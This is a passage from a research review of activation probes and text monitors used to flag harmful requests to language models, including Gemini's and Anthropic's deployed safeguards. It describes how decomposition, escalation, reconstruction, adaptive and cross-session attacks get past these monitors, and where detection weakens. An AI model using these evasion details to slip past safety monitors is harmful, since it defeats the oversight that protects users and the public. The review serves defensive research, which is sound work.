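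Mishra and colleagues applied the test to Latent Guard on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 1,048 prompts, the median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. These results support the division Zhao and colleagues proposed, in a wider range of models and without removing the template. They don't prove that the instruction-token score is a judgment of harm, because a refusal tendency shared by all the models would also give a Π of zero.

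Latent Guard wrongly flagged the same harmless prompt at different tokens in two models. The prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction token, because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

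### Catching what the model would answer

A monitor is useful to an operator only if it catches harmful requests that the model does not refuse. To test whether monitors do this, Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests that used slang, a persuasive justification or a jailbreak, and others were harmless requests that used alarming words or the same jailbreak wrapping. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

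They then tested 38 "readers", each a combination of a scoring method, a token position and a training set. For each model, they set each reader's threshold so that the reader flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% | – |
| Original Latent Guard, instruction token | 23% | 0.05 |
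| Linear probe with 4,000 training prompts, instruction token | 32% | 0.09 |
| Original Latent Guard, template token | 44% | 0.42 |
| Refusal directions, template token | 40–45% | 0.44–0.48 |
| Sentence-embedding classifiers (text only) | 33–35% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 40% | 0 |

At the template token, Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts than the model refused in 12 of the 15 models, and fewer in none. But directions built to detect refusal did just as well there. A linear probe at this position also got worse when trained on more examples of harm, whereas a probe that detected harm should have improved. With 200 training prompts, its catch rate was 8 percentage points above the model's refusal rate, and with 4,000 it was 2.5 points below.

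The other readers followed the same pattern. Every reader with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the refusal by 4 to 10 points, and every reader with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No reader had a Π between those values. When Mishra and colleagues computed Latent Guard's score one layer at a time, no layer at either position was both independent of the refusal decision and better than it.

A probe that only reads the model's decision to refuse can still outperform the refusals themselves, because its score is graded. A model may come close to refusing but still answer, and the score reflects how close it came. The labels also inflated the gain, because a reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit of 135 replies labelled as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used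 none of the listed phrases. Some of the gain was real, however. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright.

This kind of gain helps little against decomposition. A model that treats each piece as an ordinary question doesn't come close to refusing it, so the score has no near-refusal to detect.

### How much of the judgment is wording

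The instruction-token score is mostly independent of the model's refusal, but it could still reflect a prompt's wording rather than its harmfulness. Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard, which uses this score, with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. The TF-IDF classifier ranked harmful above harmless prompts better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.75 against a median of 0.62. It was trained on 4,000 prompts and Latent Guard on only 200, but training Latent Guard on the same 4,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

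Linear probes at the same token did better, at 0.81. A classifier trained on the same prompts reached 0.79 using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text. When both used a small neural network instead of a linear formula, they tied. So for most prompts, the probes could have got the same information from the text.

Persuasion was an exception, which matters here because escalation also works through framing. On harmful prompts with a persuasive justification, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, a clear advantage in all 15 models. The models refused only about 5% of these prompts, while some instruction-token readers detected as many as 26%. This is the study's best sign that a harm signal can remain when a model no longer refuses. However, the linear probe needed 4,000 labelled prompts to gain its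 advantage, and a stronger text classifier might match it.

The probes with the most training data were also better at ignoring alarming words in harmless requests. But with a threshold chosen for such requests, the linear probe raised false alarms on jailbreak wording instead. It flagged 59% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, while the models refused 4% of these requests.

Probes with narrower training can fail much more severely. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets as their training examples, but detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. Random guessing would detect half, so a score near zero means that the probe had learned a cue that made harmful prompts in the new data look harmless.

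To find the cue the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly, labelling the rest harmful. Accuracy recovered to at least 83% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the phrasing of harmful requests in those collections. Wang and colleagues also point out that a simple word-count classifier nearly matched the probes on familiar data, but almost any method does well there, so this is weaker evidence of what the probes had learned.

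When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models themselves answered correctly at least 96% of the time, including on the two collections where the probes had failed. The weakness was in what the probes had learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, and better training data might correct it.

### The same request in softer words

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how plainly 647 harmful requests stated their intent while keeping the intent the same. Given eight tries at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them at least once when the wording was blunt and 340 when the wording only implied the intent. The model's internal harm reading fell as the wording became less blunt, and it was much lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused.

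Two probes caught 67% and 71% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered, at thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary user prompts. Their AUROC, which was above 0.9 on all the indirect requests together, did not show this difference.

The pieces of a decomposed task should be even harder to detect, because a single piece may contain no trace of the aim, whereas Karne's softest versions still imply it somewhere in the prompt. When the aim is present, training can make detection depend less on wording. A text classifier caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%, after fine-tuning on every version of each request and on harmless requests at matching levels of bluntness. Researchers could train a probe on similar data, but it would need whole conversations to learn an aim that no single message reveals.

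An attacker can also choose wording to evade a particular probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts. It blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence it faces.

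On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 tasks without any defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probe's threshold to flag about 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. A probe on an earlier layer separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it mostly detected topic or source.

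The adaptive attack shows that the probe was fragile, but not what it was reading. An attacker who can test a detector repeatedly may find its weak points regardless of whether it reads harm, wording or the model's plan to refuse. Users of a commercial service also can't normally see a probe's scores, so the attack requires more knowledge than many real attackers would have.

### Predictions for conversations

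All of this evidence comes from single prompts, but the three explanations lead to different predictions for a probe that reads the activations after each new user message.

| What the probe reads | Decomposed task that the model answers | Escalating conversation that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Scores stay close to those of harmless conversations on the same subject, and a text classifier does equally well | Scores depend on how explicit the messages are, and stay low if the final request is indirect |
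| The plan to refuse | Scores stay low, because the model is not close to refusing any piece | Scores fall as the model becomes willing, and successful attacks score lower than failed ones |
| Harm beyond the wording | Scores rise as the pieces arrive, although the model answers all of them | Scores rise as the requests approach the harm, whether or not the model complies |

The last row assumes that the model has worked out what the messages mean together. In an escalating conversation, this may take little more than understanding the final request, but in a decomposed task the model has to infer an unstated purpose. Because it may fail to do so, low scores on decomposed tasks would fit all three explanations. High scores on tasks that the model complied with would be much more informative.

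Existing multi-turn results don't show which of these the probes detect. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, probe scores fell during Crescendo conversations, much as they would if the probes detected a plan to refuse, but the probes read the tokens of the model's answer, not the tokens before it. Das and Fioretto's probes did well on decomposed requests, but the system prompt told the model to refuse such requests, so the probes may have detected a growing tendency to refuse. Reading the last token of the user's message makes this less likely, if Mishra and colleagues' single-prompt results also hold for multi-turn conversations.

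### Controls for a multi-turn study

The disagreement test could be extended to escalating conversations. Researchers would have to replay one fixed transcript to every model, because models write different answers and their conversations would otherwise diverge within a few turns. They would then record which models refuse the final message and compute Π from those refusals. They would also need to judge the full replies, since a list of refusal phrases misses too many refusals.

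On decomposed tasks the model may refuse too rarely for this, as in the workplace tests by Kothamasu and colleagues. It would then mean little for a probe to catch more attacks than the model's own refusals, because those catch so few. A more useful measure would be the share of attacks the probe catches among those the model answered, at a low false-positive rate, which Karne used for single prompts.

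Researchers could also change the model's willingness to comply while keeping the conversation fixed, for example with a more or less cautious system prompt, or with a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply. If the probe's score changed with willingness, it would be detecting the model's plan to refuse. To test whether the probe responds to wording, they could train text classifiers on the same conversations, or replace one essential piece of a task with a similar question that doesn't contribute to the goal. The replacement should lower the score of a probe that detects the joint purpose of the requests, but make little difference to one that responds to their subject.

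The result can also depend on which tokens the probe reads. Mishra and colleagues tested only two positions, using probes that read one token at a time, and they note that such probes would miss a judgment spread over several tokens. In a long conversation, a model has many more positions where it could represent what the user wants, so a negative result from the last token alone would not be conclusive.

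Researchers could rule out refusal as an explanation by testing whether a probe can detect a harmless hidden purpose. For example, they could train it to distinguish people planning a surprise party from people who ask equally ordinary questions about restaurants, cakes and driving times for unrelated reasons. The model would have no reason to refuse either group, so the probe's success could not come from a plan to refuse. If the probe also beat text classifiers trained on the same conversations, wording alone would be an unlikely explanation.

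## What happens to activation probes in long conversations and deployed safeguards?

Harm can appear anywhere in a conversation, so a safeguard on a public service usually scores every token and combines the scores. A long conversation has thousands of tokens, and the rule for combining their scores affects which kinds of misuse a probe can detect.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described probes built for their commercial models. Both found ways to detect a small amount of harmful content in a long text, but neither tested a task in which every turn is innocuous.

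### Combining thousands of scores

The simplest rules are the mean of all the scores and the maximum. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Attention weighting computes

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), with wₜ = exp(q·aₜ).

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, aₜ is that token's activation vector, and q is a second list of weights, trained so that informative tokens count for more. This attention is part of the probe and separate from the language model's own attention.

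Suppose four conversations have 100 tokens each. In the first, three consecutive tokens form a harmful passage and score 0.9 each, and the rest score 0.1. In the second, the evidence of harm is weak throughout, and every token scores 0.3. The third and fourth are harmless. The third has one alarming word that scores 0.9, and its other tokens score 0.1. The fourth is a technical discussion in which every token scores 0.2. The rolling window covers three tokens, and attention gives each token that scores 0.9 fifty times the weight of a lower-scoring token.

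| Conversation | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, short passage | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Harmful, spread throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harmless, one alarming word | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Harmless, technical discussion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the mean ranks the conversation with spread-out evidence above both harmless ones, but it ranks the conversation with the short harmful passage below the harmless technical discussion. The maximum can't distinguish the passage from the alarming word. At a threshold of 0.5, rolling means and attention both detect the passage but miss the spread-out evidence. Lowering their threshold to 0.25 would catch both harmful conversations but also flag the harmless one with the alarming word.

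These differences increase with length. If the first conversation grew to 100,000 tokens and every new token scored 0.1, its mean would fall to 0.10002 and its attention score to 0.101, while its maximum of rolling means would stay at 0.9. However, any maximum is also more likely to cause a false alarm on a long harmless text. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a text with 1,000 windows would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a text with a million windows about 63% of the time.

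None of these rules adds up evidence as Bayes' rule does. In the earlier example, each of the seven sub-requests added about 1.1 to the log odds of malice. The mean and maximum stay at 1.1 from the first request to the seventh, while the sum rises to 7.7. A probe that summed its scores would need harmless messages to lower the total, or every long conversation would eventually cross the threshold.

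The language model might also combine the evidence itself. If its activations on the latest message reflected the joint purpose of all the messages, a few late tokens would score high, and a rule made for short passages would work well on a decomposed task. Otherwise, the same rule would have only a series of low scores to work with.

The best rule also depends on the data. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means for probes, but found that it did worse than attention or the plain mean on their high-stakes conversations, probably because the labels often depended on the whole text. The rules based on a maximum performed nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where the label may have depended on particular words.

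### Gemini and the million-token prompt

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the input only, at a layer halfway through the model. Most of the probes were trained without long prompts, because including them made training take 22 times as much compute.

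The long test prompts were collections of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack prompts also contained a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Each request was complete, so a probe had to find it but not piece it together.

Most of the designs first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector yₜ. An attention probe then has several "heads", each of which learns its own weights and takes its own weighted average. A design called MultiMax keeps each head's highest score instead:

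score = max over t of (v₁·yₜ) + … + max over t of (v_H·yₜ),

where H is the number of heads and each v is a learned list of weights. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

The evaluation used long prompts and multi-turn conversations, and compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the same text.

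| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 5% |
| Selected rolling probe | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% |
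| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |

The probes that used the mean or ordinary attention failed on long attacks, as in the invented example. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too many long inputs, but the ordinary attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. Part of the failure may come from using one threshold for prompts of all lengths. Because the probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, an operator could have lowered the threshold for them, but Kramár and colleagues don't report how many more attacks that would have caught.

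The selected probe mostly solved the problem of length without any long training examples. But it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short single-prompt attacks, possibly because the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks but flagged more of the harmless conversations that resembled them. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 61 such harmless conversations, of which the selected probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12. When the researchers chose thresholds using a smaller penalty for missed attacks, the selected probe flagged only one of the 61 but missed 39% of the multi-turn attacks.

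A language model wrote these multi-turn attacks to escalate from benign or ambiguous questions to explicitly malicious requests over several turns. A filter that read only the last message might have caught many of them, but Kramár and colleagues don't report results for one. We therefore can't tell whether the probe used the earlier turns or only recognised an openly harmful request. The researchers also scored whole inputs and did not test whether a probe could detect an attack partway through a conversation.

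The selected probe did worst when the harmful request was implicit. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a story and counted only rewrites that still got a harmful answer from the model. The probe missed 42% of these, and Flash missed 21%.

According to the paper, its findings informed the probes Google has since added to public versions of Gemini. However, it reports error rates only for test sets, not for live use. Many of these rates also have wide margins, because probes of the same design varied with the random starting point of training. The researchers trained each probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

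### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used two text classifiers, one that read the user's prompt and one that read the model's reply without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past it. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into scattered fragments, which the input classifier did not put together. In other attacks, the reply used harmless substitutes for sensitive terms, and the output classifier did not have the prompt that explained what they meant.

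The exchange classifier that replaced them first reads the prompt, then reads the reply in batches as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable only after the model had begun to answer, because the reply tended to reassemble the fragments in a recognisable form. A classifier trained to read inputs worked well once it could also see the reply, so they did not need a new training method.

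Two later systems reduced the cost. The first used a small text classifier to screen all exchanges and a larger one to examine those it flagged. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening, and a text classifier reads only what the probe escalates, about 5.5% of traffic. The final score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score.

The figures in the table come from the January 2026 preprint. "Serious breaches" are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

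| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues' ICLR abstract gives a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.036%, but the preprint attributes these figures to the two text classifiers run in sequence, without a probe. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

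The breach rates are based on very few breaches: 13 in the earlier system, two in the exchange classifier and one in the final system. At the earlier system's rate, each of the newer systems would have had about four breaches for the number of queries it received, so luck could explain some of the improvement. The reduction in computation is much more certain.

### How Anthropic trained its probe

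Cunningham and colleagues had one label for each exchange, but their probe makes a prediction at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless questions, and only one later becomes harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 during the shared opening, because half of the examples with that opening have the label "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers weight the training error at token t in proportion to

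exp(z̄ₜ),

where z̄ₜ is the average score, before the sigmoid function, over the latest 16 tokens. An average of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of an average of −3. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided it recognises the harm when it appears.

This suits a service that has to decide when to stop a reply, but it does little to make the probe's score rise gradually as weak evidence arrives.

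Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack Anthropic's safeguards. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. More succeeded against a small text classifier, and slightly fewer against one about three times as large. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

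Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers, whose scores on the attacks were more alike. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same data they used to report the result, which could exaggerate the benefit, though equal weights did nearly as well.

For this test, they cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than DeepMind's longest prompts. They don't report results by number of turns or separately for reconstruction attacks, so we can't tell from the low overall success rate how well the probe alone detected scattered fragments.

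### Requiring sustained evidence

A probe that scores short passages can flag harmless text because of a few technical terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training the probe on several high-scoring windows at once. They averaged the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest averages, so a text needs eight suspicious windows to score high. The training also penalises uneven scores in harmless examples, which discourages the probe from scoring isolated words highly. Applying the same penalty to harmful examples tended to make detection worse, since real evidence can appear in separate places.

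On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the AUROC of Anthropic's probe design from 0.974 to 0.982. The improvement was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where He and colleagues report that the share of harmful exchanges caught rose by 35.55%. Their other figures suggest they mean percentage points. On general high-stakes conversations, the method improved scores by only about one point or less on a measure that emphasises low false-positive rates.

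The choice of harmless examples again had a large effect. On the same measure, which runs from 0 to 100, a probe based on DeepMind's rolling design scored 93 when separating biology attacks from ordinary chats, but 20 when the harmless conversations were also about biology. The new method scored 96 on the first test and 68 on the second.

"Sustained" here could mean as little as a single sentence, because neighbouring windows overlap and the eight highest can all lie within 23 consecutive tokens. In use, the probe smooths its scores with a running average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each token. After 100 tokens, an earlier score has about 0.003% of its original weight. Evidence from an earlier message can therefore affect the current score only if the model's later activations still contain it.

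Performance improved when He and colleagues raised the number of windows averaged from four to eight, but fell at sixteen, probably because the average then included windows with little evidence. This is a problem for any rule that has to detect both a brief harmful passage and a purpose spread over a whole conversation.

He and colleagues also warn that a long expert discussion can produce a steady pattern of activations that resembles malicious planning. In the invented example, a harmless technical discussion would score 0.3 throughout, just like the harmful conversation with spread-out evidence, and no rule for combining the scores could separate the two. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens in long discussions. Its two detailed examples of remaining errors are shorter, simpler requests from players for advice about a game in which they spread a disease.

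### Pieces inside one context

Of the tests in these papers, only the reconstruction attacks split the harmful request into pieces. They show that a safeguard can detect some requests whose fragments are far apart in one prompt. The model often reassembled the fragments in its reply, which made the request easier for the exchange classifier to detect.

How well a probe works also depends on what the model can work out, as Sel et al. found with encoded text. He et al., who include several of the same researchers, encoded harmful messages with ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read, and the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. After they taught the model each cipher, the AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, although they had not retrained the probes.

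In a reconstruction attack, the model has to combine the fragments to answer the hidden request. In a decomposition attack, the user combines the answers, so the model can respond well to every turn without working out what the requests are for. Success against reconstruction attacks is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect decomposition, even when all the turns are in one context. None of these papers tests conversations in which every request and every reply would be acceptable on its own.

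## Do activations add anything to monitors that read the whole conversation?

A service can also look for cumulative intent by giving the whole conversation to a second language model and asking what the requests achieve together. This monitor has the same text that the activations come from, so in principle it could infer anything about the user that a probe could reveal. Activations could still help if reading them takes much less compute than running the monitor, or if the protected model infers something that the monitor misses.

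No published study appears to run a probe and a whole-conversation text monitor on the same decomposed tasks. Researchers have tested text monitors on these tasks more thoroughly than they have tested probes, so probes can be judged against the text monitors' results.

### Judging the requests together

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) developed one such monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Each time a new request arrives, a sequential monitor judges all the requests so far together. For their dataset, DecomposedHarm, they split harmful tasks for software agents into sub-tasks that look benign, and people checked the results. According to Pramod and colleagues, who build on this work, sequential monitors remained strong even when they used a cheap model. Mixing random benign requests in among the sub-tasks made the attacks harder to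 recognise.

Padding a conversation with unrelated questions doesn't necessarily hide the evidence from an ideal monitor, because a question that malicious and benign users are equally likely to ask doesn't change the odds that the user is malicious. At least part of the difficulty may therefore come from monitors missing the relevant requests among the unrelated ones. A probe on the latest message could also miss them if the activations there mostly reflect an unrelated question.

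Pramod and colleagues turned decompositions from DecomposedHarm into full conversations with an agent. The user's messages came from the dataset, and the language model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote the agent's turns and simulated every tool result. The whole benchmark has about 6,200 conversations, including a set on prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output.

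All 17 monitor configurations in the study read text. The table shows how five of them did on decomposition, with Gemma as the monitor and thresholds set to flag at most 10% of benign conversations. The harm window in the last column runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the harm window |
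|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks' joint intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the whole conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool outputs, with a prompt from Chen and colleagues | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

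Even the monitor that sees only the agent's current message has an AUROC of 0.904, so much of the harm in these conversations is visible in individual steps. Reading the whole conversation still cuts the share of attacks missed from 22% to 4%. In Garg's terms, 0.904 estimates the floor and 0.960 the ceiling, so a probe tested on these conversations would have little room to show that the model had combined the requests.

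The floor may be too high, because Gemma's prompt included the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's turns, which could have made single messages more revealing. Pramod and colleagues removed the goal from the prompt for 50 conversations, and the joint-intent monitor's AUROC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. But that monitor also reads the user's messages, which were the same in both versions and triggered most of its first flags. The check is therefore weak evidence about the monitor that reads only the agent's turns.

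A false-positive rate of 10% is also high. At that rate, if 100 in a million conversations were attacks, the monitor that judges the agent's latest action would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. A probe that correctly classified 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless conversations would raise about as many per attack caught.

The monitor doesn't need to be a large model. In the Qwen3.5 family, both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on decomposition down to the two-billion-parameter version. The monitor's question matters more when the threat changes. On prompt injection, where the user is innocent, the joint-intent monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the monitor that judged the agent's action reached 0.985.

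### Early and late alarms

Suppose again that a service wants to prevent surprise parties, and a user is planning one through an agent. The agent drafts an invitation at message 8. At message 12 it says that it will send the invitation to the guests. It announces at message 23 that it will book the restaurant, and does so at message 24. Drafting doesn't count as harmful, because nobody has received the invitation. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, the window is

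W = [E, O_exec] = [12, 24],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and O_exec is the tool call that carries out the final goal. A first flag at message 8 is early, one at message 15 counts, and one at message 26 is too late. DecomposedHarm's own scoring accepts any flag up to the request that makes the goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged message 1 would get full credit.

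On decomposition, the median harm window in the benchmark lasts ten messages, but the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the other flags came too early. The joint-intent monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent committed to it. If those flags counted, it would do about as well as the monitor that judges actions.

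The scores in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations used for evaluation. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of first flags in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 marked where each window begins, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 conversations.

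An early flag isn't always a mistake. An operator might want an alarm before the first harmful step, and a monitor that detected cumulative intent would ideally raise one. Pramod and colleagues count early flags as errors because they interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything harmful. Of the 21 early flags they inspected, many fell on preparatory steps and one came before any harmful content. Some early flags may be false alarms that happened to occur in a harmful conversation.

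The monitors also had trouble when the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied each harmful conversation up to the first harmful step and had the agent decline there. Most models still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies when judging the agent's actions. The joint-intent monitor usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A probe that detects the plan to refuse would have a similar problem, since its score would be highest when the model was about to stop the harm anyway.

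The harm window suits agents, whose actions can complete the task. In other decomposition attacks, the user collects the answers and acts on them elsewhere. For these conversations, *One Turn Too Late* instead proposes detecting the earliest turn at which delivering the model's draft reply would give the user enough to cause harm. A monitor with this target has to read the draft as well as the request, whether it works from text or activations.

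### The cost of rereading

A monitor that rereads the conversation at every message pays for the early messages many times. In the cost formula of Pramod and colleagues, the input cost depends on

tokens read = ℓ(V₁) + ℓ(V₂) + … + ℓ(Vₙ),

where ℓ(Vₜ) is the length of the text that the monitor reads at its t-th check. For a conversation of 30 messages with 100 tokens each, checking every message means reading 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 46,500 tokens, compared with 3,000 to read it once. Doubling the conversation to 60 messages raises the total to 183,000. A service can reduce this by storing the computation for text that the monitor has already processed.

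Generating the monitor's written output takes additional compute. For the models they ran themselves, Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers to get each score, and they estimate that step-by-step reasoning makes each answer ten to a hundred times as long.

Checking less often saves more computation. If the monitor read the 30-message conversation only after messages 10, 20 and 30, it would process 6,000 tokens. But an alarm could then come up to nine messages late, which would be too late for some attacks, since half of the harm windows last ten messages or fewer. A probe can check every message with almost no computation, according to the timings in *NeuroFilter*.

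### Misuse spread over many accounts

Rereading one conversation doesn't help if the attacker has split the task across separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this case and tested it on security exercises that a weaker model divided among agents running GPT-5.2, none of which saw the full task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that read one session at a time caught nearly all decomposition attacks within a single session but only about 20% of those distributed across sessions.

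Their stateful monitor works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request, with its session so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A separate embedding model turns the same text into a vector, and the system assigns it to the cluster of earlier sessions with the most similar vectors.
3. Each cluster stores its average vector and a list of its most suspicious sessions with their scores, whichever accounts they came from.
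4. If the new request looks suspicious enough by itself, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, another model reads the related sessions together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Suppose one request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, and three related sessions need a total of 1.2. Sessions with scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 would trigger a review together, although none would do so alone. Summing the scores is closer to adding up evidence than keeping only the highest score, though the scores are not true log odds.

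Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless transcripts and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
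| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Remembering other sessions helps modestly, but false alarms are still a problem. With 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals. Detection was also worse with more background traffic, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the system seldom ran a joint review.

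The clusters link accounts by the content of their requests, so the method doesn't need proof that the accounts belong to one person, but it does need the pieces of an attack to resemble one another. Sun and colleagues' limit still applies when an attacker's requests look just like everyone else's. Six testers who could see the monitor's internal scores attacked it for two months and found that an attack could be scattered across neighbouring clusters. The final version therefore compares each request with several clusters.

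In the same tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but within a single conversation the flag rate levelled off after the first few thousand tokens. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a codebase. Monitors that were shown more of the history still missed the task, but a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. A text monitor, like a language model, can evidently have all the evidence and still fail to combine it.

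To use activations here, an operator would have to store something from each session and join the records. A probe could supply the suspicion scores in the first step, or activation vectors could replace the embeddings in the second, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested neither. Stored vectors would also not stay useful for long. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one version of a model. Vectors from before and after an update might therefore not be comparable, although text from before the update would still be readable.

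### A learned boundary and written reasoning

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, describe a defence that looks much like an activation monitor. Their neural barrier function treats a conversation as a moving point and tries to stop it from crossing into a harmful region. It updates a vector of 768 numbers with each user message:

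xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

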